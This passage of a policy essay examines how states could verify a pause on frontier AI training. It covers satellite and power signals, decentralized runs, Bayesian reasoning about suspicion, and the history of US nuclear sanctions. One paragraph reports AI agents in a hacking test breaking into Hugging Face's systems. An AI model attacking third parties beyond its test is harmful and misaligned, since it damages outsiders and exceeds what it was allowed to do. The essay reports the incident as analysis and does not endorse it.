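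A developer can split a run across several sites, each of which trains a copy of the model on different data and exchanges updates with the others at intervals. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although Epoch AI expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

Groups of volunteers and small companies already train models over ordinary internet connections, on a far smaller scale. One such model, INTELLECT-1, has 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on a trillion tokens (fragments of words). By a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, its training took 6 × 10²² operations, about one eight-thousandth of the example run. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a later internet run that was substantially larger than any before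 it and produced a model with 72 billion parameters.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that such training is growing about 20-fold a year and could technically work at frontier scale, but that the people doing it are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. A state, however, may already own enough chips.

MIRI revised its draft agreement to make it harder to spread a secret training run across many small sites. The draft would have required the registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, so a cheat could have linked thousands of clusters just below the limit. MIRI added a limit on memory, which it calculates would nearly double the cost of such a scheme and multiply the number of sites by five. A secret frontier run would then need tens of thousands of sites. Technicians would have to visit all of them, and MIRI thinks it highly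 unlikely that every technician would keep quiet. MIRI has an interest in showing that its agreement could work, but spreading out a run to escape satellites means that more people have to know something about it.

Several proposals rely on those people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests using financial intelligence to look for unexplained hiring and chip rentals, interviewing researchers and people close to them, and offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists the records kept by suppliers of specialised data centre parts as a way to find hidden sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns that states may be unable to gather intelligence on work inside military facilities, and it relies on whistleblowers to report what other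 methods miss.

A whistleblower can be the best source, since one engineer may know what the run is for, how large it is and who ordered it. But the government that receives the information has to persuade others to believe it, and publishing the details may endanger the engineer.

### Why size is a poor guide to the result

Even a government that measured a run exactly would have to guess how capable the resulting model was, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. After two years, 25,000 chips could produce a model as capable as the example run's in the same 145 days. After five years, 3,125 chips would be enough, on a site of about 3 MW that satellites might well miss. A fixed compute threshold would therefore permit more and more capable models. If governments kept lowering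 the threshold to prevent this, they would have to find smaller and smaller sites.

Proposed limits on AI training differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training above a stated number of operations. One sets the limit at 10²⁴, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The example run would exceed the first two limits but not 10²⁷, though both proposals with that limit would still require a licence for it. The example site would reach the lowest limit in about seven hours. Two hundred H100s would take 145 days and draw only about 0.2 MW.

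Computation after the main training run weakens the link further. Developers commonly have a model that has learned from text attempt problems, then reinforce the methods that lead to correct answers. They can also let a finished model work longer on each question and choose the best of many attempts. In both cases the model spends much of the time generating text, as it does when serving customers, so an outside observer would have trouble distinguishing these activities from customer use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for training after the first stage.

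### Copies, leaks and accidents

Training produces a file containing the model's parameters, or weights. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 72-billion-parameter model take up 144 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. A state can copy them, move them to another building and use the model inside its own ministries without anyone abroad noticing. Training releases nothing like the radioactive xenon from a nuclear test, which foreign sensors can pick up. A state can also acquire a model without training one, by stealing the weights.

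At this stage outsiders learn mostly from what people reveal. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, discussed the company's computing resources and training, and Huawei's AI systems, in unusual detail. It compares his claims with technical papers, supply-chain data and industry reporting to judge which were credible. An intelligence service would have to do the same, and would also want to know who leaked the transcript and why.

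An accident can expose a capability that its owner did not intend to show. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to the technical report it published in August. The agents had been taking part in a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI could examine its own systems and chose to publish what it found. A state with a secret programme would have every reason to say nothing, and the victim might be left with evidence of a skilled attacker but no proof of who it was. The attack also did not show outsiders how much computation had gone into the models.

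### Release as the nearest thing to a test

A model's release is the closest equivalent to a nuclear test. The date and the developer are public, and anyone with access can find out what the model can do. DeepSeek released its R1 model, with downloadable weights, on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek reported that R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent in a day as investors wondered whether developers would need so many chips. Specialists had followed DeepSeek for some time, but the release made it common knowledge that a Chinese company was close to the frontier.

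The release revealed much less about how DeepSeek had done it. In its technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1, the company reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. That is 57 days on a cluster drawing perhaps 2 or 3 MW, too little to stand out in a satellite image. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than one per cent of the example run. The company said its figures excluded earlier research and experiments, and outsiders kept arguing about how many chips it had.

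OpenAI and DeepSeek also gave different accounts of where R1's ability came from. OpenAI said it had seen signs of distillation, which is training a model on the output of a stronger one. Distillation can transfer much of the stronger model's ability at a small part of the cost. DeepSeek's researchers later told reviewers at the journal *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. People who downloaded R1 could test its ability, but they could not settle that dispute by using the model.

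If a state released a powerful model during a pause, other governments would have to find out how and when it got the model before calling it a defector. The state might have finished training the model before the pause began, distilled it from a permitted model, or stolen the weights. The release would prove that somebody had trained a capable model, but perhaps not that this state had done so after promising to stop.

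A state can also decide not to release its models. Bomb designers have a strong reason to explode a device, but AI developers can measure a model's abilities in private. Companies release models because they want customers, while a government that wanted a model for its own military or laboratories might never need to release it.

Outsiders may therefore learn about a model late and only in part. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many included proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so mathematicians could verify those results without trusting OpenAI. The Next Web reported that the company warned the other results could contain errors. The manuscripts were strong evidence that a very capable model existed, but outsiders could not test it on their own problems and had to rely on OpenAI's account of how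 it had produced the results. If OpenAI had not published the manuscripts, outsiders might not have known how good the model was.

### The signals compared

The table scores these signals on the five useful properties of a nuclear test. The scores are judgements and assume the other state has not agreed to inspections or chip registration. The on-site meter is the exception, since a government could install one only by agreement.

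| Signal | Happens at one moment | Many parties can detect it | Outsiders can attribute it | Hard to deny | Demonstrates the capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test above about 500 tonnes, not decoupled | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Chip purchases | No | Partly, through trade and company records | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Construction and power supply | No, takes many months | Yes, for large sites | The site yes, the user not always | Yes | No |
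| Heat and power use | No | Partly | The site yes, the user not always | Only that the site is busy | No |
| Power meter at the site | No, readings build up over hours | No, only parties with access | Yes | Partly, other work can look similar | No |
| Whistleblower or leaked document | Yes, if someone publishes it | Only after publication | Usually | No | Rarely |
| Accident or intrusion | Usually | Partly, often the victim first | Slowly, if at all | Partly | Partly |
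| Published results from an unreleased model | Yes | Yes | The publisher | Partly | Partly |
| Release of a model | Yes | Yes | The releaser, not always the trainer | Yes | Yes, but not how or when the state got it |

A government can combine several of these signals. If a whistleblower gave it the address of an undeclared site, and a thermal image showed a large building there running day and night, the two together would be much stronger evidence than either alone. The government would still have to convince other governments that the whistleblower was right about what the chips were doing, and they would have no obvious deadline for responding.

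## How a state reasons when silence proves little

Suppose a pause on frontier AI training has been in force for a year and nobody has reported a violation. A government that kept its promise would like the others to count that year in its favour, but they can do so only if cheating would probably have been detected. Seismic stations would almost certainly pick up a nuclear test of several kilotons unless the tester had muffled it, so a year without a signal is good evidence that nobody carried one out. A year without reports of secret AI training is much weaker evidence that none took place. That weakness helps a covert defector and hurts a state that complied, which has no easy way to show that it is any different.

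### What a quiet year is worth

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for revising a belief when evidence arrives or fails to arrive. Let p be a government's initial suspicion, meaning the probability it gives to the rival's cheating. Let d be the chance that cheating would set off an alarm, and f the chance of a false alarm about a rival that complies. After a year with no alarm, suspicion is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

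and after an alarm it is

pd / [pd + (1 − p)f].

In an invented example with no false alarms, the rival cheats in 200 of 1,000 pauses like this one, so p is 20 per cent. If monitors catch 90 per cent of cheats, 20 go unnoticed among 800 honest states, and a quiet year cuts suspicion to 20/820, or about 2.4 per cent. If monitors catch only 30 per cent, 140 go unnoticed, and suspicion falls only to about 15 per cent, even though an honest rival behaved the same way in both cases.

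If the monitors also raise a false alarm about one honest state in ten, then with 30 per cent detection they raise 60 correct alarms and 80 false ones. A government that receives an alarm should therefore put the chance of cheating at 60/140, or about 43 per cent. That is too high to ignore, even though more than half of the alarms are false. Silence also becomes slightly less reassuring: the chance that a state is cheating when no alarm is raised is now 2.7 per cent with strong detection and 16 per cent with weak detection.

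Weak monitoring mostly leaves governments believing what they believed before. If monitoring had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation over a year and never raised a false alarm, a government that initially saw a 5 per cent chance that its rival was cheating would lower that to 3.6 per cent after a year in which monitoring found nothing. A government that started at 50 per cent would lower its estimate to 41 per cent. Two allies who disagreed about the rival before the pause would have little more reason to agree after that year.

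The 90 per cent figure has a nuclear precedent. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards target of roughly that chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. Diversion usually means taking material from plants that inspectors already visit, so the figure is a better guide to monitoring declared data centres than to finding hidden ones.

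There are two reasons to expect a lower figure for AI. First, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a cheat would choose the route monitors watch least well, so the system is roughly as good as its weakest part. If monitors would catch 90 per cent of forbidden runs at registered sites but 30 per cent at secret ones, a careful cheat faces a 30 per cent risk of being caught. Second, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* predicts that secret AI research will be harder to find than past secret weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only inputs with much physical presence and research needs relatively few chips. Nobody knows the true figure, but it must depend on the size of the hidden site. A year in which monitors find nothing is better evidence against a site of 100,000 chips than against one of 1,000.

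A long silence should lower suspicion more than a short one, but only up to a point, because a rival that complied last year may start cheating this year. Suppose suspicion starts at 20 per cent and monitors have an independent 30 per cent chance each year of catching a programme already under way. If no new programme can start, three quiet years lower suspicion to 15 per cent, then 11, then 8. If a compliant rival has a 5 per cent chance of starting one each year, suspicion levels off at about 12 per cent however long the silence lasts. With a 90 per cent chance of detection, it would level off at 0.6 per cent. These figures overstate how much weak monitoring can reassure, since monitors who overlooked a site last year will probably overlook it again.

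### Monitoring that deters without reassuring

Detection as weak as 30 per cent may still be nearly enough to stop states from cheating. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. In the worked example each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances secretly and gets away with it, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A country caught in time ends up in the race. If q is the chance of that, cheating does not pay as long as

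3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q ≤ 2.5,

which requires q to be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

A government that initially put the chance of a holdout at 20 per cent would still put it at 14.5 per cent after a period in which monitoring had a 32 per cent chance of detecting one and found nothing. If it knew that its rival had these payoffs and had done this calculation, it would have had little reason to start as high as 20 per cent. But governments do not know how much their rivals value winning, and much of their initial suspicion is a guess about that. Gan says that no evidence guides the values used in the example.

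Reassurance also takes more monitoring than deterrence. In the same example, the most monitoring that both countries would agree to pay for gives about a 49 per cent chance of catching a cheat within twelve months. They would need about three and a half times as much to reach 90 per cent.

Silence also becomes weaker evidence of compliance as a pause goes on. Chips keep accumulating, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster. In Gan's calibration, it needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts after a year and 5.7 months if it starts after two. Monitoring that has a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat within 12 months has only a 17 per cent chance within 5.7 months.

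Gan assumes that every finding is true and public, so the model leaves out the false alarms and disputes that make real evidence hard to interpret. It also counts only the resources that monitoring takes, and not the military secrets that inspectors might learn, which the political scientists Coe and Vaynman consider a main reason why arms control is rare.

### When suspicion is enough to leave

A government that cannot remove its suspicion has to decide how much it can live with. Let c be the cost of leaving the pause while the rival is complying, which includes starting a race that nobody wanted. Let L be the loss from staying in while the rival cheats. With suspicion p, staying has an expected cost of pL and leaving has an expected cost of (1 − p)c. Leaving is better when

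p > c / (c + L).

With c = 1 and L = 9, the threshold is 10 per cent. A government with strong monitoring stays after a quiet year because its suspicion has fallen to 2.4 per cent. With weak monitoring, its suspicion is still 15 per cent, so it leaves even though it has no evidence that anyone cheated. Its suspicion was above the threshold at the start, and it would have joined only in the hope that monitoring would lower it.

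This result depends heavily on L. The table keeps c at 1 and the initial suspicion at 20 per cent, and allows for 10 per cent false alarms.

| Loss from staying while the rival cheats (L) | Threshold | Quiet year, 90% detection (suspicion 2.7%) | Quiet year, 30% detection (suspicion 16%) | Alarm, 30% detection (suspicion 43%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| 3 | 25% | Stay | Stay | Leave |
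| 9 | 10% | Stay | Leave | Leave |
| 49 | 2% | Leave | Leave | Leave |

In the last row, the government would leave no matter what the monitors reported. In the first row, it would stay no matter what weak monitoring reported, but an alarm from strong monitoring would raise its suspicion to 69 per cent and make it leave. Weak monitoring affects the decision only if L is between about 1.3 and 5.1 times c. With 90 per cent detection, the range widens to 0.4 to 36 times c. Better detection therefore helps most with governments that greatly fear losing, but not so much that they would tolerate hardly any suspicion.

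The right value for L is hard to determine. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, analyse an agreement that relies on tamper-resistant devices built into AI chips. They value mutual compliance at 1 and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. In their main example, winning an AI race is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Secret cheating would then make sense only if a state had more than a 74 per cent chance of winning.

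Their numbers also imply how likely cheating must be before a state does better by leaving. Suppose that a state has an even chance of winning the race if it leaves openly, but only a 10 per cent chance if it stays while its rival cheats. If the rival is complying, leaving lowers the state's expected payoff by 1 − (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.325. If the rival is cheating, staying lowers it by 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.54. The state therefore does better by leaving when the probability of cheating is above about 38 per cent. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, this threshold drops to 12 per cent. Gan's payoffs give a threshold of 79 per cent, because a country that waits while the other advances does only slightly worse than it would in a race.

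All of these examples imply that L is less than nine times c, so the 10 per cent threshold describes a fairly frightened government. That may still be the right case to worry about. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their model is very sensitive to the value of winning, and a government that expected defeat to be permanent could easily set that value high enough to put its threshold below 10 per cent.

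The rule simplifies the decision in other ways. It treats leaving as a single choice, although a government could instead demand an inspection or quietly prepare to resume training. It also assumes that leaving in time recovers most of the loss and that c is positive. If a government would rather race ahead of a compliant rival than pause alongside it, and expects to get away with it, it will leave even without any suspicion.

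A government also has to consider how suspicious its rival is. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, study two players who each usually prefer that neither arms, but would arm if they expected the other to. Each player also has a small chance of being a type that always arms. Under some conditions, this makes an arms race certain. The most nervous players arm in case they are facing such a type, slightly calmer players arm because they expect the nervous ones to, and so on. If such types are rare enough, exchanging messages can bring the chance of a race close to zero, even though the messages are free to send and nobody can check them. So two governments that both want a pause to last could still wreck it, but talking might help them more than their low trust in each other would suggest.

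### Punishing when nobody cheated

Those calculations treat the pause as a single decision. If governments expect to keep deciding for years, each can make its future restraint depend on the evidence it sees. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled this strategy in a cartel, a group of firms that restrict output to keep the price high. The firms all see the market price but not each other's output, and the price may fall because one of them overproduced or because customers bought less.

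The firms agree on a trigger price. When the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then start cooperating again. Weak demand will sometimes push the price below the trigger and start a price war even though every firm has kept to the agreement. In this model all price wars start this way, because the threat of a price war makes cheating unprofitable and so no firm cheats.

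The firms can work this out, so they know that a low price results from weak demand, but they punish one another anyway. If they excused one low price because everyone was obviously innocent, a firm could overproduce next time and expect to be excused too. Each firm also does best by competing while the others compete.

The cost appears in the value of the agreement to a firm,

V = δ/(1 − β) + (γ − δ) / [1 − β + (β − β^T)F].

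Here γ is the firm's profit in a normal period and δ is its profit in each period of a price war, which lasts T − 1 periods. β is the weight the firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's, and F is the chance in any normal period that the price falls below the trigger. The first term is what the firm would earn without a cartel, and the second is the gain from cooperating. A higher F or a longer price war makes that gain smaller. But the firms cannot set F to zero, because a trigger that never went off would not deter cheating.

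Green and Porter give an example close to Porter's estimates for American railways in the 1880s. In each week of cooperation, there is a 2.5 per cent chance that a ten-week price war begins. The firms cooperate for 40 weeks on average between price wars, so they spend a fifth of their time punishing one another even though nobody has cheated.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that governments in an AI pause review the evidence every three months. Each review has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, and an alarm suspends the pause for six months. Over ten years, false alarms alone would lead them to spend about 20 months training frontier models. A cartel can end a price war and raise its prices again, but governments could not undo 20 months of progress in AI. Each suspension would leave them with more capable models, and possibly with a different country in the lead.

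Green and Porter list four conditions that an industry must meet for their model to apply, and an AI pause clearly meets only one of them. The industry has to be stable over time, but the number of chips and the efficiency of training would keep changing during a pause. Firms must be able to vary only their output, so that they cannot single out a suspect for punishment. Governments have an advantage here because they can impose sanctions on one country. The evidence has to be an imperfect guide to conduct, which is certainly true of AI. Finally, everyone has to see the same evidence, but in an AI pause intelligence services would hold much of it.

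Waiting for more evidence can reduce mistaken punishments. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) considers players who agree to choose among several actions with set probabilities. Others see only the actions, so one odd choice does not prove that a player has broken the agreement. The players collect observations and punish only when a statistical test rejects the hypothesis of compliance. If they care enough about the future, they can sustain any outcome that is possible and gives each player at least what it could secure alone. Kimpson and colleagues similarly pooled a day's simulated power readings rather than rely on single readings. But a government that waits for a conclusive test gives a cheat time to work, and the 100,000-chip training run described earlier would finish in 145 days or less.

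### When each government sees different evidence

Evidence about AI training would often reach only one government, a situation that game theorists call private monitoring. Firms in a cartel, by contrast, all see the same price, so they all know when to start a price war.

Matsushima and Kandori (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, describe a problem for colluding firms that can cut prices secretly. Each firm sees only its own sales, so a firm with poor sales may suspect cheating when firms that sold well do not. It must then decide whether to start a price war that the others will not understand and may mistake for cheating.

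Suppose two allies watch the same rival, each with a 30 per cent chance of detecting cheating and a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, and their errors are independent. Both initially put the chance of cheating at 20 per cent. One receives an alarm and raises its estimate to 43 per cent. The chance that its ally has also had an alarm is then (0.43 × 0.3) + (0.57 × 0.1), or about 19 per cent. If sanctions need both of them, the first ally has good reason to suspect cheating but stronger reason to expect to act alone, because there is about an 81 per cent chance that its ally has had no alarm.

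Sharing the evidence would help the allies. Two alarms would raise suspicion to 69 per cent, while one alarm and one silence would put it at 37 per cent. But each ally would have to trust the other's report, as the United States asked other governments to do over Lop Nur.

Even very similar evidence may not be enough for states to coordinate punishment. Mailath and Morris (2005), in *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*, study players whose private observations are nearly identical. For many strategies, some run of observations can leave one player convinced that it is time to punish but almost certain that everyone else thinks it is time to cooperate. The players then lack common knowledge that it is time to punish.

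Kandori (2002), in the survey *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributed the difficulty of these games to the players' lack of common information. Kandori was cautiously hopeful because theorists had recently found that cooperation was possible in some of them. Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, later showed that patient players can sustain a wide range of cooperative outcomes if they can talk publicly. This requires, roughly, that each choice a player might make affects the evidence others see in a distinguishable way. Secret AI training may not meet this condition, because training a model through trial and error can look much like serving customers. The theorems also describe players who meet again and again under fixed rules, while governments may expect a single secret training run to end the game.

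### Why an innocent state may keep others guessing

A complying state could sometimes clear itself by inviting inspectors, but it may not want to. Saddam Hussein had no weapons of mass destruction in the late 1990s. When he told his inner circle this, he rejected a suggestion that Iraq remove all doubt, apparently because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, use his case to introduce a model of why a state might leave others unsure whether it is armed.

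In the model, a big power with advanced weapons faces a small power that has none. The small power can pay to develop them, and may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. The big power decides whether to attack. It may be a dove that never attacks, a hawk that attacks even an armed opponent, or an opportunist that attacks only if the small power is probably unarmed. There is also a small chance that the small power is "crazy" and might share its weapons with terrorists.

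Suppose an opportunist gains 2 by attacking an unarmed small power and loses 8 by attacking an armed one. It holds back if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the small power is armed, so doubt can protect the small power without its paying for weapons. In the cases Baliga and Sjöström concentrate on, a small power that cannot hide whether it is armed always tries to arm, because an opportunist would attack if it saw no weapons. A small power that can hide this may try less often, which can leave the big power better off without inspections.

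Three patterns of behaviour are possible. In the first, the big power always learns whether the small power is armed. In the second, it never learns, and even an armed small power stays quiet, because the big power would take an open display of weapons as a sign that the small power was crazy. In the third, the big power speaks first. Opportunists demand inspections, because they would use the results. Hawks and doves both send a friendly message, because they have already made up their minds and want the small power to remain unarmed. The third pattern works only if hawks are rare enough for the small power to believe the friendly message. When opportunists have to guess, they will sometimes attack a country that is armed.

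On this reasoning, other governments should be careful about treating a refused inspection as proof of cheating. A country that had fallen behind in AI might turn inspectors away to hide how little it had. The other members of a pause would still be suspicious after the refusal, and would still need to reduce that suspicion.

The model fits AI poorly in several ways. Its big power already has weapons and can only attack or hold back, but a government in an AI pause could respond to doubt by resuming training, so the doubt that protects a country from attack in the model might start a race. The weapons in the model are useful only in a war, whereas powerful AI would be useful to its owner every day. And ambiguity discourages arming only if arming is expensive enough. When weapons are cheap enough in the model, the small power tries to get them whether or not it can hide them, and a state that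 already owned the chips could train an AI in secret relatively cheaply.

Two leading AI powers would also be closer to equals than a big power and a small one. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* considers two states that invest in military strength before they bargain over a dispute. Neither has any secrets at the start, but each has reason to keep the other uncertain about how much it has built, even though this creates a risk of war.

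## Sanctions that need a finding of fact

A legislature can decide before any crisis what evidence will oblige its government to punish another state. The US Congress did this for nuclear weapons in two laws that both ended up applying to Pakistan. Under the Glenn amendment, the United States had to impose sanctions once the president determined that a non-nuclear-weapon state had set off a nuclear device. Under the Pressler amendment, it had to stop most aid to Pakistan unless the president certified every year that the country did not possess one. A president who was in doubt and made no finding therefore left aid in place under Glenn but ended most of it under Pressler.

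### Why Congress wanted a trigger

When India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, no American law set a penalty for doing so. Canada, which had supplied the reactor that made the plutonium, suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days. In 1975 seven exporting countries began meeting to agree on rules for nuclear sales. The United States, whose own nuclear material India had used, did much less. Senator John Glenn later complained that it "did nothing, absolutely nothing" about what he saw as India's broken promise of peaceful use.

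Glenn entered the Senate shortly after the test and wrote the 1977 amendment that bears his name. Rydell (1999), a former aide who helped Glenn draft a later version and still defends it, recounts its history in *Giving Nonproliferation Norms Teeth*. The 1977 law let the president waive the penalty in the national interest. In October 1981 the Reagan administration was planning to resume aid to Pakistan, which was still violating American nonproliferation law. Glenn proposed removing the waiver for India and Pakistan if either tested. The Senate agreed by 51 votes to 45, then extended the rule to every country. Glenn said years later that Congress had had "rather spotty experiences with Presidents".

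By the 1990s the United States was giving less foreign aid, so the threat to cut it off had lost much of its force. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Act of 1994 required the president to respond to a test by also stopping arms sales and government credit, barring American banks from lending to the offending government, restricting exports of sensitive goods and opposing loans from bodies such as the World Bank. Glenn's original bill contained no new penalties for tests. Two senators from opposite parties proposed them in committee, which approved them 17 to 0.

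The 1994 act also addressed Pakistani officials' long-standing argument that having the parts of a bomb was different from having a bomb. A country that gave another state key components or a design would now face the same penalties as one that gave it a finished weapon. The act gave American law its first definition of a nuclear explosive device. The definition, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*, covers any device, "whether assembled or disassembled", designed to release more nuclear energy than one pound of TNT. The test-ban network reliably detects explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 1.1 million times that threshold. For any test between those two sizes, a president might have to rely on secret intelligence or on the tester's own announcement.

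### Certifying Pakistan, 1985 to 1990

Pakistan had already lost American aid once, in 1979, without testing a nuclear device. President Carter suspended the aid under another law, the Symington amendment, after the United States discovered a uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, and American aid to the Afghan resistance came to pass through Pakistan. Congress gave Pakistan a five-year waiver on the condition that it did not test.

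In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler amendment, which required the president to certify that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of Pakistan getting one. Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* calls the first a fact and the second a judgement. In October 1986 President Reagan certified both, although intelligence reports described dramatic recent progress towards a weapon, according to *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*, a newspaper article in the CIA's files.

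The evidence was much better the following year. In July 1987 American officials arrested Arshed Pervez, a Pakistani who was trying to buy beryllium and a special steel used in centrifuges. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) publishes the internal documents, which concern another law, the Solarz amendment. It cut off aid to any government whose agents tried to smuggle such goods out of the United States. Representative Stephen Solarz, who wrote the amendment, said the president had to act if the evidence made a violation more likely than not. Lawyers at the State and Justice departments wanted the president to have as much discretion as possible, perhaps including freedom to wait for the trial. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the government's arms control agency, suspected the lawyers would "lawyer their way around"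 the law.

On 17 December 1987 a jury convicted Pervez, and the same day Reagan told Congress that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. In January he accepted that the Solarz amendment applied to Pakistan and immediately waived it, citing American strategic interests.

Reagan's certification may still have been literally true. That August an American official had told Pakistan's ruler, General Zia, that Kahuta had apparently enriched uranium above 90 per cent, although Zia had promised Reagan to stay below 5 per cent. But the certification required by the Pressler amendment concerned only a device, and enriched uranium is not a device. Under the test Congress had chosen, Pakistan could come very close to having a device without making the president's statement false.

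The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the certifications stopped in October 1990, when President Bush concluded that Pakistan had developed a bomb. Five years later, 28 F-16 fighter aircraft that Pakistan had ordered were still undelivered, according to the Congressional Record (1995). Pakistan had not tested a bomb, so a certification law can lead to sanctions without a test. It is less clear what changed Bush's mind. After the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, the United States no longer needed Pakistan as it had in 1987, but Bush certified Pakistan again that October.

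The evidence had also become stronger. Dawn's *A leaf from history* describes a CIA finding that Pakistan had machined uranium metal into bomb cores. Robert Gates, then deputy national security adviser, reportedly warned that Bush could not certify again unless Pakistan melted down the cores. The evidence and the alliance changed at about the same time, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

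The documents from 1987 suggest that the alliance mattered a great deal while the evidence could still be disputed. Adelman had asked Reagan only to delay the certification, to put pressure on Pakistan, but Reagan refused. The State Department worried that a delay would weaken Reagan's position in talks with Moscow over Afghanistan. A few days after the certification, Adelman's acting successor, Norman Wulf, warned that relations with Pakistan were unlikely to survive the end of the Afghan war unless Pakistan restrained its nuclear programme, and he was proved right within three years.

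### Two days to impose sanctions, two months to start lifting them

The Glenn amendment had never been used before May 1998. India announced its first tests on 11 May, and on 13 May President Clinton signed a determination that India, a non-nuclear-weapon state, had detonated a nuclear device. He signed one for Pakistan on 30 May, two days after its first tests. He could have delayed the sanctions for up to 30 days on national security grounds, but chose not to in either case.

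Clinton needed no intelligence for these findings, because both governments had announced their tests. The law still left the decision to him, since sanctions followed only if "the President determines" that a test had occurred. President Carter never made such a finding about the suspected explosion in the South Atlantic in 1979. In 1998, Clinton had no discretion in practice because there was no doubt that the tests had taken place.

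Other governments could act just as quickly without asking Washington for its evidence. According to the Congressional Research Service, Japan suspended loans to India on 14 May, reportedly worth nearly $1 billion, and Germany, Australia, the Netherlands, Sweden and Denmark imposed their own measures. The G8 group of large economies agreed to postpone international loans to both countries except those for basic human needs.

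The American sanctions began to come apart almost at once.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 and 30 May 1998 | Clinton imposes sanctions on India, then on Pakistan |
| 14 July 1998 | A new law exempts government credit for food exports until September 1999, and permanently exempts medicine and loans for fertiliser |
| 21 October 1998 | Congress lets the president waive most economic sanctions for a year; Clinton does so for several programmes on 1 December |
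| 25 October 1999 | Congress lets the president waive all the sanctions without a time limit; two days later Clinton waives some, more for India than for Pakistan |
| 22 September 2001 | President George W. Bush waives the remaining nuclear sanctions on both countries |

The first exemption came 62 days after Clinton imposed sanctions on India and 45 days after he imposed them on Pakistan. It had more to do with wheat exports than with nuclear weapons. Pakistan was about to buy 365,000 tonnes, and American farmers could not bid without export credit. Robert Hathaway's *Confrontation and Retreat*, published by the Arms Control Association, reports that the Senate passed the exemption 98 to 0 and that the House debate hardly mentioned nonproliferation. Clinton signed it the day before bidding closed, and the Americans won the contract.

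India lost little direct American aid. According to Hathaway, it lost $12 million of its aid for 1998, $9 million in housing loan guarantees and another $4 million to $5 million from earlier budgets. Food aid of about $92 million a year could continue. Pakistan had already lost most of its bilateral aid under the Pressler amendment, so the White House's *Glenn Amendment* fact sheet named the loss of American support for international loans as the most significant new restriction.

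In return for sanctions relief, American officials had asked both countries to join the test-ban treaty, stop making material for bombs, limit their missiles, tighten export controls and hold talks with each other. Clinton based his first waivers on a halt to testing and promises of further steps. Neither country has signed the treaty since. The 1999 law kept one nuclear condition, that the waivers would lapse for either country if it tested again.

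Sanctions imposed without a test lasted longer. Hathaway notes that Congress did not exempt most economic aid from the Pressler amendment until 1995, five years after the cut-off. The clarity of the original evidence therefore does not explain how long penalties last. Their cost to the country imposing them explains it better, and in July 1998 American wheat growers could foresee the particular day on which that cost would arrive.

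Rydell thinks the threat of sanctions delayed the tests, and quotes a former Indian president who said that international pressure had stopped planned tests in 1983 and 1995. Glenn conceded that sanctions had failed in their primary purpose of preventing a test. Both may be right, since a penalty can delay a test without preventing it. But a penalty for testing also gives a government a reason to build a bomb and leave it untested. Pakistan did that for years, and the Glenn amendment did not apply to it until 1998.

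### Evidence that a government cannot show

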